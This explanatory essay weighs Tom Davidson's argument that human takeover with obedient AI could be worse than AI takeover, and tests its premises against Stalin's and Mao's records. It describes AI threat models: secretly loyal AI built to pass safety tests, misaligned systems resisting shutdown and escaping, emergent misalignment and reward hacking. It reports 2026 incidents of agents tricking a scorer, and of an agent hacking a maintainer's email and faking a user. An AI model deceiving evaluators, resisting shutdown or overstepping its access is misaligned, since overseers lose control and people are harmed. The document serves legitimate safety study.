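# Whether human takeover could be worse than AI takeover: Tom Davidson's argument and the record of dictators

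## The question and Davidson's essay

Most writing about catastrophe from advanced AI concerns systems that escape human control. A smaller body of work concerns people who keep control of such systems and use them to rule everyone else. In 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, an Oxford group that studies the transition to very capable AI, compared the two and tentatively concluded that human takeover might be worse.

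A takeover here means seizing lasting control over the whole world against the will of nearly everyone else. In an AI takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals seize control. In a human takeover, one person or a small group seizes it using AI systems that obey them.

### What each would look like

A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to turn up, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that restraint. Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company has replaced its researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. The new systems pass every safety test and appear to respect the law. They build the same loyalty into their successors, including the ones that control military robots.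 Years later the robots seize the capital, and if the population goes on strike, AI workers replace the strikers.

That would be a coup in one country. Davidson told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast, that someone who wanted to rule the whole world might do best to take over the United States first. The country produces about a quarter of world output and leads in AI. Its new ruler could use that lead to dominate everyone else, or simply to be first to harness the sun's energy beyond the small fraction that reaches Earth.

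*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives the usual account of an AI takeover, which starts with training that goes wrong by accident. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, but the score is only a proxy for what they want, and many different goals could lead a system to the same high-scoring behaviour. So they may train a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those they intended, without noticing, because current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Once such a system is far more capable than people, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would thwart almost any goal. It could copy itself across the internet, break into critical systems or talk people into leaving it on. It need not hate people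 to harm them, because the harm comes as a by-product, for instance when it uses up resources they need to live.

Real cases might be harder to sort into human and AI takeovers. In August 2025, on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Davidson gave the example of a president who stages a coup with a robot army that seems obedient but is misaligned. By doing so, the president unknowingly prepares the ground for an AI takeover. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about extreme concentration of power, lists this blurriness as one complaint against the distinction. Another is that it hardly matters who ends up in charge, because most of the value of the future is lost either way. The first complaint is a fair warning that a takeover might be hard to classify while it was happening. But the second holds only if the two outcomes are about equally bad, which Davidson disputes.

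### Three questions

The questions of which takeover is more likely, which would be worse if it happened, and which deserves more work can have different answers, though they are easy to confuse.

Forecasts of AI capability are only part of estimating how likely AI or human takeover is. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, saw a one in three chance that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there were no slowdown (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). His estimate doesn't cover whether such a system would act for itself or on someone's behalf.

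Davidson also considers how likely each kind of takeover is. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely scenario is that AI turns out to be easy to align, with small hiccups, and that this had made him relatively more interested in human power grabs. He also thinks secret loyalty is technically easier to get than an AI that secretly schemes for itself, because a team of people or AIs works to install the loyalty and hide it from tests, whereas scheming has to arise by accident. A person can also hold office, which an AI cannot. However, misaligned systems from different companies are more likely to collude than secretly loyal ones. If one company fails to align its AI, its rivals have probably failed too, but one company's AI being secretly loyal to its chief executive is little reason to expect the same at other companies.

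Davidson assumes that humans or AI have already seized power, and asks how well the future would then go by human moral standards. He hardly considers the violence of the seizure itself. He mostly compares what the winner would do with everything afterwards, including the resources of space.

### The essay and its two versions

Davidson first published the argument in January 2025 on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. He presented it as a set of rough notes. A revised version, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, later appeared in Forethought's newsletter. In it, Davidson concludes that he is "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover".

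Davidson's January notes had leaned much the same way at the end, and he kept most of their text, but several of his changes make the case more careful. In the notes, he wrote that developers only ever reward AI systems for being nice and helpful. In the revision, he writes that they reward systems for *appearing* nice and helpful, and only in one phase of training, after the systems have learned from text full of selfishness and malevolence. He had also written that a person willing to take over the world would probably have the dark triad of personality traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). In the revised summary, he claims only that such a person is more likely than others to have them.

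One change to the summary favours the AI. In the summary of the notes, Davidson warned that an AI that seized power might have values so alien that it would do nothing worthwhile with the future, and that this was less likely with a human. The revised summary replaces this warning with a more hopeful possibility, that developers partly succeed in giving an AI good values and fail only to make it averse to seizing power to advance them. Davidson still discusses alien values in the body of the essay, where he doubts in both versions that an AI would have them.

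The argument rests on these premises:

- Present AI systems live up to human moral standards better than most people do, and developers can reward good behaviour more consistently than evolution or upbringing ever did.
- The right comparison is between the AI that would actually seize power and the person who would. Davidson calls this conditioning on takeover. It makes both candidates look worse, and he thinks that on balance it counts more against the AI.
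- An AI takeover would show above all that corrigibility had failed, meaning the AI's willingness to let people correct it, overrule it or shut it down. It would be weaker evidence that the AI's other values were bad.
- People who seize power are a bad selection of humanity, and people are more prone than AI to sadism and revenge.
- An AI able to take over would be very competent and would avoid some enormous mistakes, though a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid them equally well.

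Davidson also gives reasons to doubt that human takeover would be worse. A ruler who already has everything has less cause to mistreat people. And future systems may get only a small share of their training from HHH training, which rewards an AI for being helpful, honest and harmless. Far more may come from automated tasks that reward getting things done. Davidson accepts that such systems might waste large parts of the future.

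Davidson's essay makes an argument about what absolute rulers do, but it contains very little history. Neither version names a dictator, not even Stalin or Mao, who are obvious cases to test the premise on. The essay's only direct appeal to the record is the sentence "Humans in power have done terrible things." The closest it comes to another is a remark that people a thousand years ago might have said only God was good, which Davidson uses to show how values shift.

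### The older view, and Davidson's ranking of the risks

Davidson told 80,000 Hours in April 2025 why people who thought about superhuman AI had long paid little attention to human takeover. They expected alignment to be very hard, so an AI takeover seemed much more likely. They also expected it to be much worse, because an AI in charge would have completely alien values and do nothing of value with the future. That would be as bad as extinction, and many thought it would bring actual extinction as well. They thought even a very selfish human ruler would have most of the universe left over and might do something good with it. Davidson also gave a political reason, which he found reasonable. Talk of human power grabs can turn into finger-pointing at particular people, while nearly everyone can agree that humanity should stay in control.

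He said then only that the comparison was "a bit more complicated" and that there were some reasons to think human takeover could be worse. The strongest argument for the older view is that even a thoroughly selfish ruler can consume only so much, and what that ruler would leave to others matters a good deal to the comparison.

Four months later, Davidson seemed to reverse his essay's ranking of the dangers. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him how high AI-enabled coups should rank among the dangers of advanced AI, he placed them "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance. He added that because so few people worked on the problem, an extra person or pound would do more good there.

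This fits the essay, because importance in this sense combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening and would destroy 70% of the value of the future, while a human takeover has a 5% chance and would destroy 90%. Human takeover would then be the worse event, but the expected loss from AI takeover would be larger, at 7% against 4.5%. And if a hundred people already work on AI takeover for each one who works on coups, the next recruit may still do more good by joining the smaller group. The interview was also about a slightly different topic, AI-enabled coups, which include coups that never spread beyond one country. Those would not be human takeovers in the sense used here.

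### When obedient AI is the danger

Comparing the two risks matters in practice because the standard remedy for AI takeover, an AI that reliably does what it is told, is also what a would-be dictator needs. If the risks were unrelated, people could work on both without deciding which is worse.

The most careful version of this argument is in *Misalignment or misuse?* by the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025). They consider AI that surpasses humans at virtually every intellectual task. If it is misaligned and able to dominate humanity, it has a reason to do so, since power and resources help with almost any goal. If it is aligned, it pursues the goals of some group, which could be its designers, its users or a government. It can then do to humanity on that group's behalf whatever it could have done for its own ends, and nothing in its goals protects the people outside the group.

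They see possible ways around this problem. The group could in principle include everyone whose interests count morally, leaving nobody outside it. Alignment also comes in degrees, so there might be enough to prevent an AI takeover but too little to make conquest practical. For instance, a system might share its operators' current goals but not adopt new ones when the operators change their minds, which would make it a poor tool for a long campaign. They admit that such a system might soon become misaligned. They therefore call the relation a trade-off and ask which way current techniques push it.

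They answer that many of these techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. The same methods that make a model helpful and honest can make it serve bad ends more faithfully. A little further training can remove a model's refusals, and a company's own staff can use the methods to train a model toward goals of their choosing. One such method is constitutional AI, in which a language model supplies the feedback for training. They cite its developers, who acknowledged that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". They infer the risk from how the techniques work, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. Their "misuse" is also broader than human takeover, since it includes a lone user who gets help with a biological weapon, so their point about company staff is the one that bears on Davidson's question.

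Davidson himself is less sure that progress on alignment makes coups more likely. As he told AXRP, a president who wants a robot army only has to *believe* that it will obey. If everybody knew that alignment was unsolved, a sensible president would hold back, and solving it would then make a coup more likely. But the usual fear is of AI that seems aligned and isn't. In that case the coup goes ahead whether or not alignment is solved, but solving it lets the president keep power, perhaps indefinitely, instead of eventually losing it to misaligned AI. Solving alignment would then turn an AI takeover into a human one, and whether that is an improvement depends on the answer to the essay's question.

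*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by a writer who posts as nonplus, appeared in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026. The LessWrong version (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment works, in the sense that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. More than half of that probability comes from routes involving a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of a company come to about 8%. This figure is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the firm's growing power and could step in.

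These are one person's estimates, with wide ranges, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings. The 23% depends on two assumptions that rule out AI takeover, so it isn't directly comparable to a forecast of AI takeover. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, that scenario contributes a little under 12% to the overall probability of human takeover. Any chance of human takeover in worlds where alignment fails would add to that.

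## Would an AI that seized power have better values than a person who did?

Davidson first compares the values of people and AI systems in general, then narrows the comparison to those that would seize power. He thinks AI systems in general have better values than people, because of how each group gets its values.

### How people and AI systems get their values

Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. People often learn to be selfish as they grow up, too, because someone who quietly takes more than a fair share usually gets to keep it. Society tries to punish this, but nobody can read another person's thoughts or watch that person all day. Developers can monitor an AI in training much more closely, because they can record what it does and often read the reasoning it writes before it answers. They can also reward it for kindness far more often than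 any parent could reward a child. In the version of the essay that Forethought published, Davidson concedes that developers may increasingly reward bad behaviour by mistake once AI systems are clever enough to make poor work look good, but he thinks the amount of reward for good behaviour will still exceed anything in human life.

Tests of early models give this some support. A LessWrong commenter quoted an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and human players played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the humans. But models differed a lot. In a game where players could see how others had recently behaved, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other. The commenter also cautioned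 that the models had no money at stake and nothing to spend it on, so they lost nothing by being generous.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, worries more about AI takeover than Davidson does. Yet in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, he made a similar judgement about current models. He compared what Claude 3 Opus would want if it could fully think through its values with what a median human would want after doing the same. A median human is not the sort of person who tries to take over the world, but Hubinger still called it a close call and said he would probably pick Claude.

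### Judging only those who seize power

The question compares only people and AIs that would seize power, which excludes most people and every well-behaved AI. The more widely values vary, the worse the values of those that remain can be. Davidson points out that the range of human values is fairly familiar. Nearly everyone likes happiness, friendship and games, though some people also want awful things. Nobody knows nearly as much about the values of future AI. So although he expects AI to have better values than people on average, he gives AI values a much wider spread.

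Some numbers show how this can reverse the ranking. They are an illustration and not Davidson's. Give every person, and every AI that developers might produce, a score for how good its values are by human standards. Human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. AI scores follow one with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2. Only those who score below −1 seize power. For a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, the average score of those who seize power is

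μ − σφ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (−1 − μ)/σ.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the share of the curve that lies below a. For both groups a is −1, so about 16% of each seize power, and φ(a)/Φ(a) is about 1.525. The people who seize power average 0 − 1.525, or about −1.53. The AIs that do so average 1 − 2 × 1.525, or −2.05. In this example, the AIs that seize power have worse values than the people who do, even though AIs as a group have better values on average.

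This result depends entirely on the wide spread for AI values. If that spread were 1.25 instead of 2, the two kinds of usurper would come out about equal. The human spread reflects real differences between people, but the AI spread mostly reflects ignorance about what training will produce, so better knowledge of AI values could shrink it.

### Corrigibility and good values

Davidson then qualifies the idea of a cut-off on values, because anyone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to take over, however good the results they want. An AI that cared only about curing disease could cure it faster if it ran the world. People and AI systems refrain from taking over mostly because they are committed to cooperating and to respecting the law and other people's freedom. In an AI, these commitments include corrigibility.

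That is why he treats an AI takeover as weaker evidence about the AI's other values. In support, he mentions the view, which he links to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that corrigibility is "unnatural" because a system with goals has a reason to stop anyone from changing them. If so, corrigibility could be hard to train even where good values are not hard to train.

To include this in the example, suppose that seizing power depends on a separate trait, restraint, and that the 16% of each group with the least restraint seize power. Let ρ be the correlation between restraint and good values, so that 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always go together. The values of the people who seize power then average −1.53ρ, and the values of the AIs that seize power average 1 − 3.05ρ.

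| Correlation ρ | People who seize power | AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.66 | −1.01 | −1.01 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −2.05 |

AIs that seize power have better values on average than people who do, as long as the correlation ρ is below about 0.66. Nobody has measured ρ, and it may differ between AIs and people. Davidson thinks a takeover would be only moderate evidence that an AI has bad values, but that selection for bad values could be very strong among people, because self-obsessed people are the most likely to try. If the correlation is 0.4 for AIs and 0.8 for people, the AIs average −0.22 and the people −1.22. If the correlations are swapped, the AIs average −1.44 and the people −0.61.

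The answer depends on whether seizing power is stronger evidence about a person's character than about an AI's. Davidson thinks it is stronger evidence of bad values in an AI, but he expects an AI to have much better values than a person before the seizure is taken into account.

### If alignment is hard

Hubinger disputed that head start in the LessWrong thread. He said Davidson's view is right if alignment turns out to be easy, but wrong if it's hard. He guessed that alignment would be easy enough if companies kept to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, plus a little training on human feedback. But he expected them to add far more reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes, as OpenAI had with its o1 model, and thought this would probably make alignment much harder.

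Davidson agreed that the difficulty of alignment affects how likely an AI takeover is, and asked whether it also affects how bad one would be. The reply was that it does, because harder alignment means worse values in whatever AI takes over. In the example, harder alignment lowers the AI's mean. If the mean is 0.5 instead of 1, the AI stays ahead only while ρ is below about 0.33. If the mean is 0, the AI falls behind at any positive correlation.

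Another commenter thought that reinforcement learning would weaken the argument but not defeat it, because a model's values depend mainly on its training data, which developers choose. Someone else already expected any AI capable of a takeover to be misaligned, so learning that one had taken over would not change their view of its values. On that view, selection among AIs hardly matters, and the comparison depends on how hard alignment is.

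By November 2025, Hubinger thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", but his main worry was about training that was still to come. Companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, and these tasks reward an AI for gathering money and influence. An AI that developed long-term goals of its own would also have a reason to behave well in training, so that developers left those goals alone. In early 2024 he had put the chance that this route would end in catastrophe at 20–25%, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he still rated it the most concerning one. Developers had not yet done enough of this kind of training to test his concern.

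### What automated tasks reward

Davidson's worry about automated tasks is a milder version of this. As internet text runs out, developers may turn to environments where a program checks whether the AI won a game or fixed a piece of software. Training in these environments would reward habits like making progress minute by minute and avoiding anything the task doesn't need. It might also make the AI averse to clocks that show the work is running late.

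He still expects an AI trained this way to keep something from its HHH training and to create a lot of value. But he thinks the mix of training will probably vary by industry. An AI counsellor or teacher would get plenty of training in kindness, while systems for research, engineering or logistics might get only a little. This matters more than he suggests, because an AI that does research or runs infrastructure seems much better placed to seize power than an AI counsellor. He proposes changing the tasks, for example by training a software-writing AI inside a simulated company with colleagues and customers, and occasionally grading how it treats them.

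Two incidents in 2026 look a lot like the conduct he describes. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents most often wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

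*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the other incident, which happened in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to help it complete its assignment. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a fake user to argue its case and hacked the maintainer's email.

Neither incident involved sadism or revenge, which fits Davidson's view of AI. However, an AI that treats a person as an obstacle to a coding task shouldn't be trusted with control of the world. The problem also seems to extend beyond one company's methods. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied agents that get a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Its results suggest that this behavior arises when any capable model is given an imperfect measure to aim for, and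 that reinforcement learning doesn't correct it.

Christiano, who told the story of the Claude agent in a lecture in November 2026, warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. Part of the reasoning behind this forecast concerns values. As Field describes it, training on people's ratings gives an AI an incentive to score well, which is different from teaching it to want to help.

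### Alien goals, and good behaviour in training

Davidson doubts that an AI would have alien values because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI systems pick up. He therefore expects an AI to care about things people can understand, and he expects developers to mostly succeed in getting it to care about good things.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that networks trained by reinforcement learning have often ended up with goals quite different from the intended ones. One example was a network that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours, because doctors often photograph a suspicious growth with a ruler beside it. Another commenter pointed out that this doesn't quite contradict Davidson, since finding rulers is the wrong goal but still a human concept. The first commenter accepted the point, but suspected that goals will become harder to put into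 human terms as systems grow more complex.

There is some evidence for that hunch. Researchers sometimes describe in plain words what one part of a network does, then replace that part with something that does only what they described. According to the same thread, the replacement often doesn't work. But even if Davidson is right about concepts, he also needs his claim about developers, because a future devoted to rulers would be easy to understand but have no value.

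A different objection to the core of his first premise is that a capable enough AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would be just as polite as a kind one, so rewarding politeness couldn't distinguish between them.

In the thread, someone asked for evidence that Claude 3.5 would turn nasty if researchers fooled it into thinking it controlled the world. The commenter who had compared Claude to a covert narcissist conceded that it would probably keep playing its nice character, but said the worry was about much more capable successors. Hubinger similarly says that developers could easily catch the misaligned behaviour seen up to late 2025, because the models wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words, but he expects later models to hide it better.

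Timing also matters, because an AI that pretends in order to protect its goals will protect whichever goals it has when it becomes able to pretend. If its values are already kind, pretending would preserve them. Davidson's premise is therefore safest if kindness comes early in training and the long, outcome-driven tasks come late, though those tasks might still change the AI's goals before it could protect them.

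### Is cruelty a human trait?

Davidson thinks AI is less prone than people to sadism and revenge, because an AI with alien values would have no reason for either and because developers will try not to encourage such traits. The first argument is awkward for him, since he doubts that AI will have alien values. If an AI learns its concepts from human writing, it will learn the concept of cruelty too.

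In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a little further training could bring out cruelty in an AI model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Betley's team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. One of the test questions asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. This effect, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious, is called emergent misalignment.

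Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity they named the "toxic persona", which is strongest when the model processes quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from human text, and training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them.

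Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the test on four openly available models. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and trained a control on good answers from the same field. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had another AI grade the replies. The models trained on harmful answers gave misaligned replies 17–35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls. When the researchers searched a million web pages for text that activated the internal patterns responsible for the misalignment, they found many stories about villains and domination.

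This doesn't prove those stories taught the models to be cruel. Vetter and colleagues searched a stand-in for the models' real training data, which is secret. Training on the human-written pages they found didn't reliably make a model malicious, but training on question-and-answer pairs that an AI wrote from those pages made up to about 10% of replies malicious. Still, the tendency does seem to exist before the harmful training starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a shared structure in one model before any such training. Blocking it throughout the training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, though it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on.

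Cheating during training may have a similar effect. Hubinger reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that reward hacking in real training environments has led to egregious misalignment. Wang and colleagues found milder effects when they trained a model to cheat on real coding problems. It deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more, but scored 0% on their main test for malice.

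They also found signs that good conduct is fairly robust. When they mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared only once about a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code cut the misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. They caution that other kinds of misalignment may not be so easy to fix.

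Giving a villainous answer to a test question is very different from having a settled wish to make people suffer, so Davidson may still be right that sadism is more likely in a human ruler. But he can't assume that an AI would be free of it. Developers can repair a model they still control by retraining it on a few good examples, but an AI that had already seized power would be unlikely to let them.

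## What the record of dictators shows

Three of Davidson's claims about people who seize power can be tested against history: they tend to have dark triad traits, they may be cruel out of sadism or revenge, and they make enormous mistakes. The obvious test cases are Joseph Stalin, who dominated the Soviet Union from the late 1920s until he died in 1953, and Mao Zedong, who led Communist China from 1949 until he died in 1976. Under both men hunger killed far more people than executions did, so whether their records show cruelty or mistakes depends largely on why the famines happened.

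### Stalin's famine

In late 1929 Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms and soon ordered the destruction of the kulaks, or better-off peasants, as a class. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007), in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen*, used Soviet archives to reconstruct this campaign and the ones that followed. In the first months of 1930 the secret police shot about 18,000 people, imprisoned 47,000 and deported nearly 100,000 families. The peasants resisted, and the police counted 13,754 mass demonstrations that year.

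Famine followed in 1932–33. Estimates of the death toll range from about 5 million to nearly 9 million. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites one well-known figure of up to 6.5 million. The estimates differ because officials stopped registering many of the deaths, so demographers have to compare censuses taken years apart and guess how many people would have been born, died or moved away in normal times.

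False information contributed to the famine. Officials overestimated the 1932 harvest, and Stalin set grain quotas that the farms couldn't meet, though he later lowered some of them. But he knew that people were starving. In January 1933 he ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus to look for food. That April the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote to him that officials were torturing villagers to make them hand over grain. Stalin sent some food, but replied that the farmers were sabotaging the state and in effect waging war on it.

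Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to kill Ukrainians because they were Ukrainian or was willing to break peasant resistance whatever the consequences. In either case, his ideology led him to treat hungry farmers as enemies, and he kept taking their grain. His actions were too deliberate to call a mistake, but they aren't clear evidence of sadism.

### The Great Terror

Stalin intended the killings of the Great Terror of 1937–38. On 3 July 1937 he told regional party secretaries to have the most hostile of the returning kulaks and criminals shot, and to report within five days how many there were. At the end of the month the NKVD, his secret police, issued Order 00447, which gave 65 regions quotas for executions and prison sentences. Local police chiefs asked for higher quotas, as the order invited them to do.

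| Order 00447 | Executions | Prison sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original quotas, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by Stalin's Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases approved only within the NKVD | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Sentences carried out | 386,798 | 380,599 |

The police killed about 247,000 more people in separate operations against Poles, Germans and other minorities, which had no quotas. Ethnicity was enough for a conviction, and the police were careless in establishing it. In the Perm region, only 390 of the 4,142 people arrested in the operation against Germans were German. By November 1938 the police had shot about 687,000 people in all. Estimates that add deaths in camps and under interrogation go up to about 1.2 million.

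Gregory and colleagues argue that all this was a rational way to stay in power. In their model, a share α of the population are enemies, and a revolt succeeds if that share exceeds some limit θ. The police can tell an enemy from a harmless citizen with probability ρ. Among the people they label as enemies, the share who really are enemies is

q = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)).

To bring the share of enemies down to θ, the dictator has to remove a fraction m of the population, where

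m = (α − θ) / (q − θ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people are enemies and the dictator can tolerate 4%. With perfect information, he needs to remove about 1% of the population. If the police are right 90% of the time, he has to remove 3.6%, and about two thirds of the victims are innocent. If they are right 70% of the time, he has to remove 14%, and about nine in ten are innocent. The published version, *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (2011), concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not real enemies.

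Stalin and his officials said they would accept harm to innocent people in order to catch the guilty. Stalin told citizens to report their suspicions even if only 5% were correct. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the NKVD, said it was "better that ten innocent people should suffer than one spy get away". Relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that the prisoners were innocent, with almost no effect. By contrast, in 1930, when the targets were easier to identify, Stalin's Politburo had complained about local officials who punished poorer peasants by mistake.

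However, three campaigns in one country are too few to test the model well, and one of its predictions looks wrong. The model implies that a more secure dictator will kill fewer people, yet Gregory and colleagues judge that Stalin controlled the government and police more firmly in 1937 than in 1930. They explain the extra killing in 1937 by saying that he now saw enemies everywhere, including in the party and the NKVD. But they also say that Stalin decided who counted as an enemy. So the killing may have been a rational response to beliefs that came from ideology or paranoia.

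Some writers put more weight on malice. The historian Baberowski's *Scorched Earth* (2012) opens with the novelist Martin Amis's remark that "Stalin did it because Stalin liked it". Stalin arrested the wives of several close associates, including his deputy Vyacheslav Molotov. Gregory and colleagues see these arrests as loyalty tests, but Stalin could also have ordered them because he enjoyed tormenting his associates. The quotas are harder to explain by sadism, since the victims were strangers Stalin never saw. He also ended the mass operations with a single decree in November 1938, which makes them look more like a policy than a compulsion.

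### Mao's famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward to industrialise China rapidly while moving peasants into communes. The state abolished wages, private grain stores and food markets, and stopped peasants from moving elsewhere. When the communal kitchens ran out of food, people had no other way to get it.

Meng and colleagues cite estimates of 16.5 million, 30 million and 45 million deaths from the resulting famine of 1959–61. Ansley Coale made the lowest estimate in 1981, and Frank Dikötter made the highest in 2010, after working in local party archives. Much of the difference comes from how many deaths each researcher thinks went unrecorded and what death rate they treat as normal for a poor country.

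Meng and colleagues calculate that, even after the state had taken its share, the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass deaths. Yet more people died in regions that grew more food per head. Their explanation is that the state set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and took a larger share from productive regions.

For example, suppose the state expects one region to harvest 500 kg of grain per person and another to harvest 250 kg, and plans to leave 220 kg per person in each, so it sets quotas of 280 kg and 30 kg. If both harvests fall 20% short, the more productive region grows 400 kg and keeps 120 kg, while the other grows 200 kg and keeps 170 kg. If each person needs 140 kg to survive, people in the more productive region starve even though the two regions together have enough.

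Meng and colleagues estimate that this inflexibility explains 32–43% of the deaths. An earlier study they cite attributes about 16% to the political radicalism of local leaders, who took more grain than they had to. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that bad information and a rigid system caused millions of deaths that nobody intended.

### Lushan and the Cultural Revolution

Mao was partly to blame for the bad information. He had been telling officials for some months to exaggerate less and slow down when party leaders met at Lushan in July 1959. There Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote him a private letter that praised the Leap but criticised its waste and its inflated harvest figures. Mao circulated the letter, accused Peng of leading a clique against the party and dismissed him. The party then punished more than 3 million people as "right opportunists".

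After that, an official who admitted to a poor harvest took a serious risk. The state took too much grain that autumn, and deaths peaked the following spring. The government later blamed local leaders for reporting harvests that didn't exist, but Mao had just shown them that people who told the truth would be punished. Most of the deaths came after Lushan, although nobody can say how many people would have lived if Mao had listened to Peng.

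There is little sign that Mao wanted peasants to starve. He wanted to build a powerful communist China and win the argument with his critics, and he cared too little about the peasants for their deaths to change his mind quickly. This callousness is part of psychopathy, so it fits the dark triad better than it fits Davidson's worry about sadism.

Revenge is easier to see in the Cultural Revolution, which Mao began in 1966 by urging students to attack officials, teachers and supposed traitors to communism. He feared that China would drift back toward capitalism, and he wanted to bring down colleagues who had gained influence after the famine. One was Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, who had said in 1962 that the famine was mostly caused by human error. Liu died in custody in 1969 after his captors denied him proper medical care. Student militants called Red Guards beat Peng, who died in custody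 in 1974.

Most victims of the Cultural Revolution had never personally opposed Mao. Estimates of the death toll vary, mostly from several hundred thousand to about 2 million, because researchers rely on local histories that are far from complete. Soldiers and officials restoring order probably killed more people than the Red Guards did.

Even on the lowest estimates, the two famines killed over 20 million people. The Great Terror and the Cultural Revolution together killed perhaps 1 to 3 million. Dogma and the refusal to hear bad news therefore caused far more deaths than sadism or revenge.

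### Are Stalin and Mao typical?

Most autocrats do nothing on this scale, and some govern fairly well. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked at 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, and compared their countries' economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Such deaths come at more or less random times, so a change in growth afterwards is plausibly due to the change of leader.

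In "Do Leaders Matter?", Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found that growth often changed sharply when autocrats died, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. A leader one standard deviation better than another raised an autocracy's growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. Mao is one of the clearest cases. China grew by 1.7% a year under him and 5.9% a year afterwards. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, but they had only 22 deaths of democratic leaders to study and could have missed one. They also found no sign that leaders did more economic damage the longer they ruled, a pattern one might expect if power corrupts.

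In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) compared economic growth under regimes that lasted at least five years. More autocracies than democracies performed very well, but more also performed very badly. The successful autocracies tended to have a group of insiders who could remove a bad leader without losing power themselves. If this is right, those autocracies are a poor guide to how a world ruler whom nobody could remove would govern.

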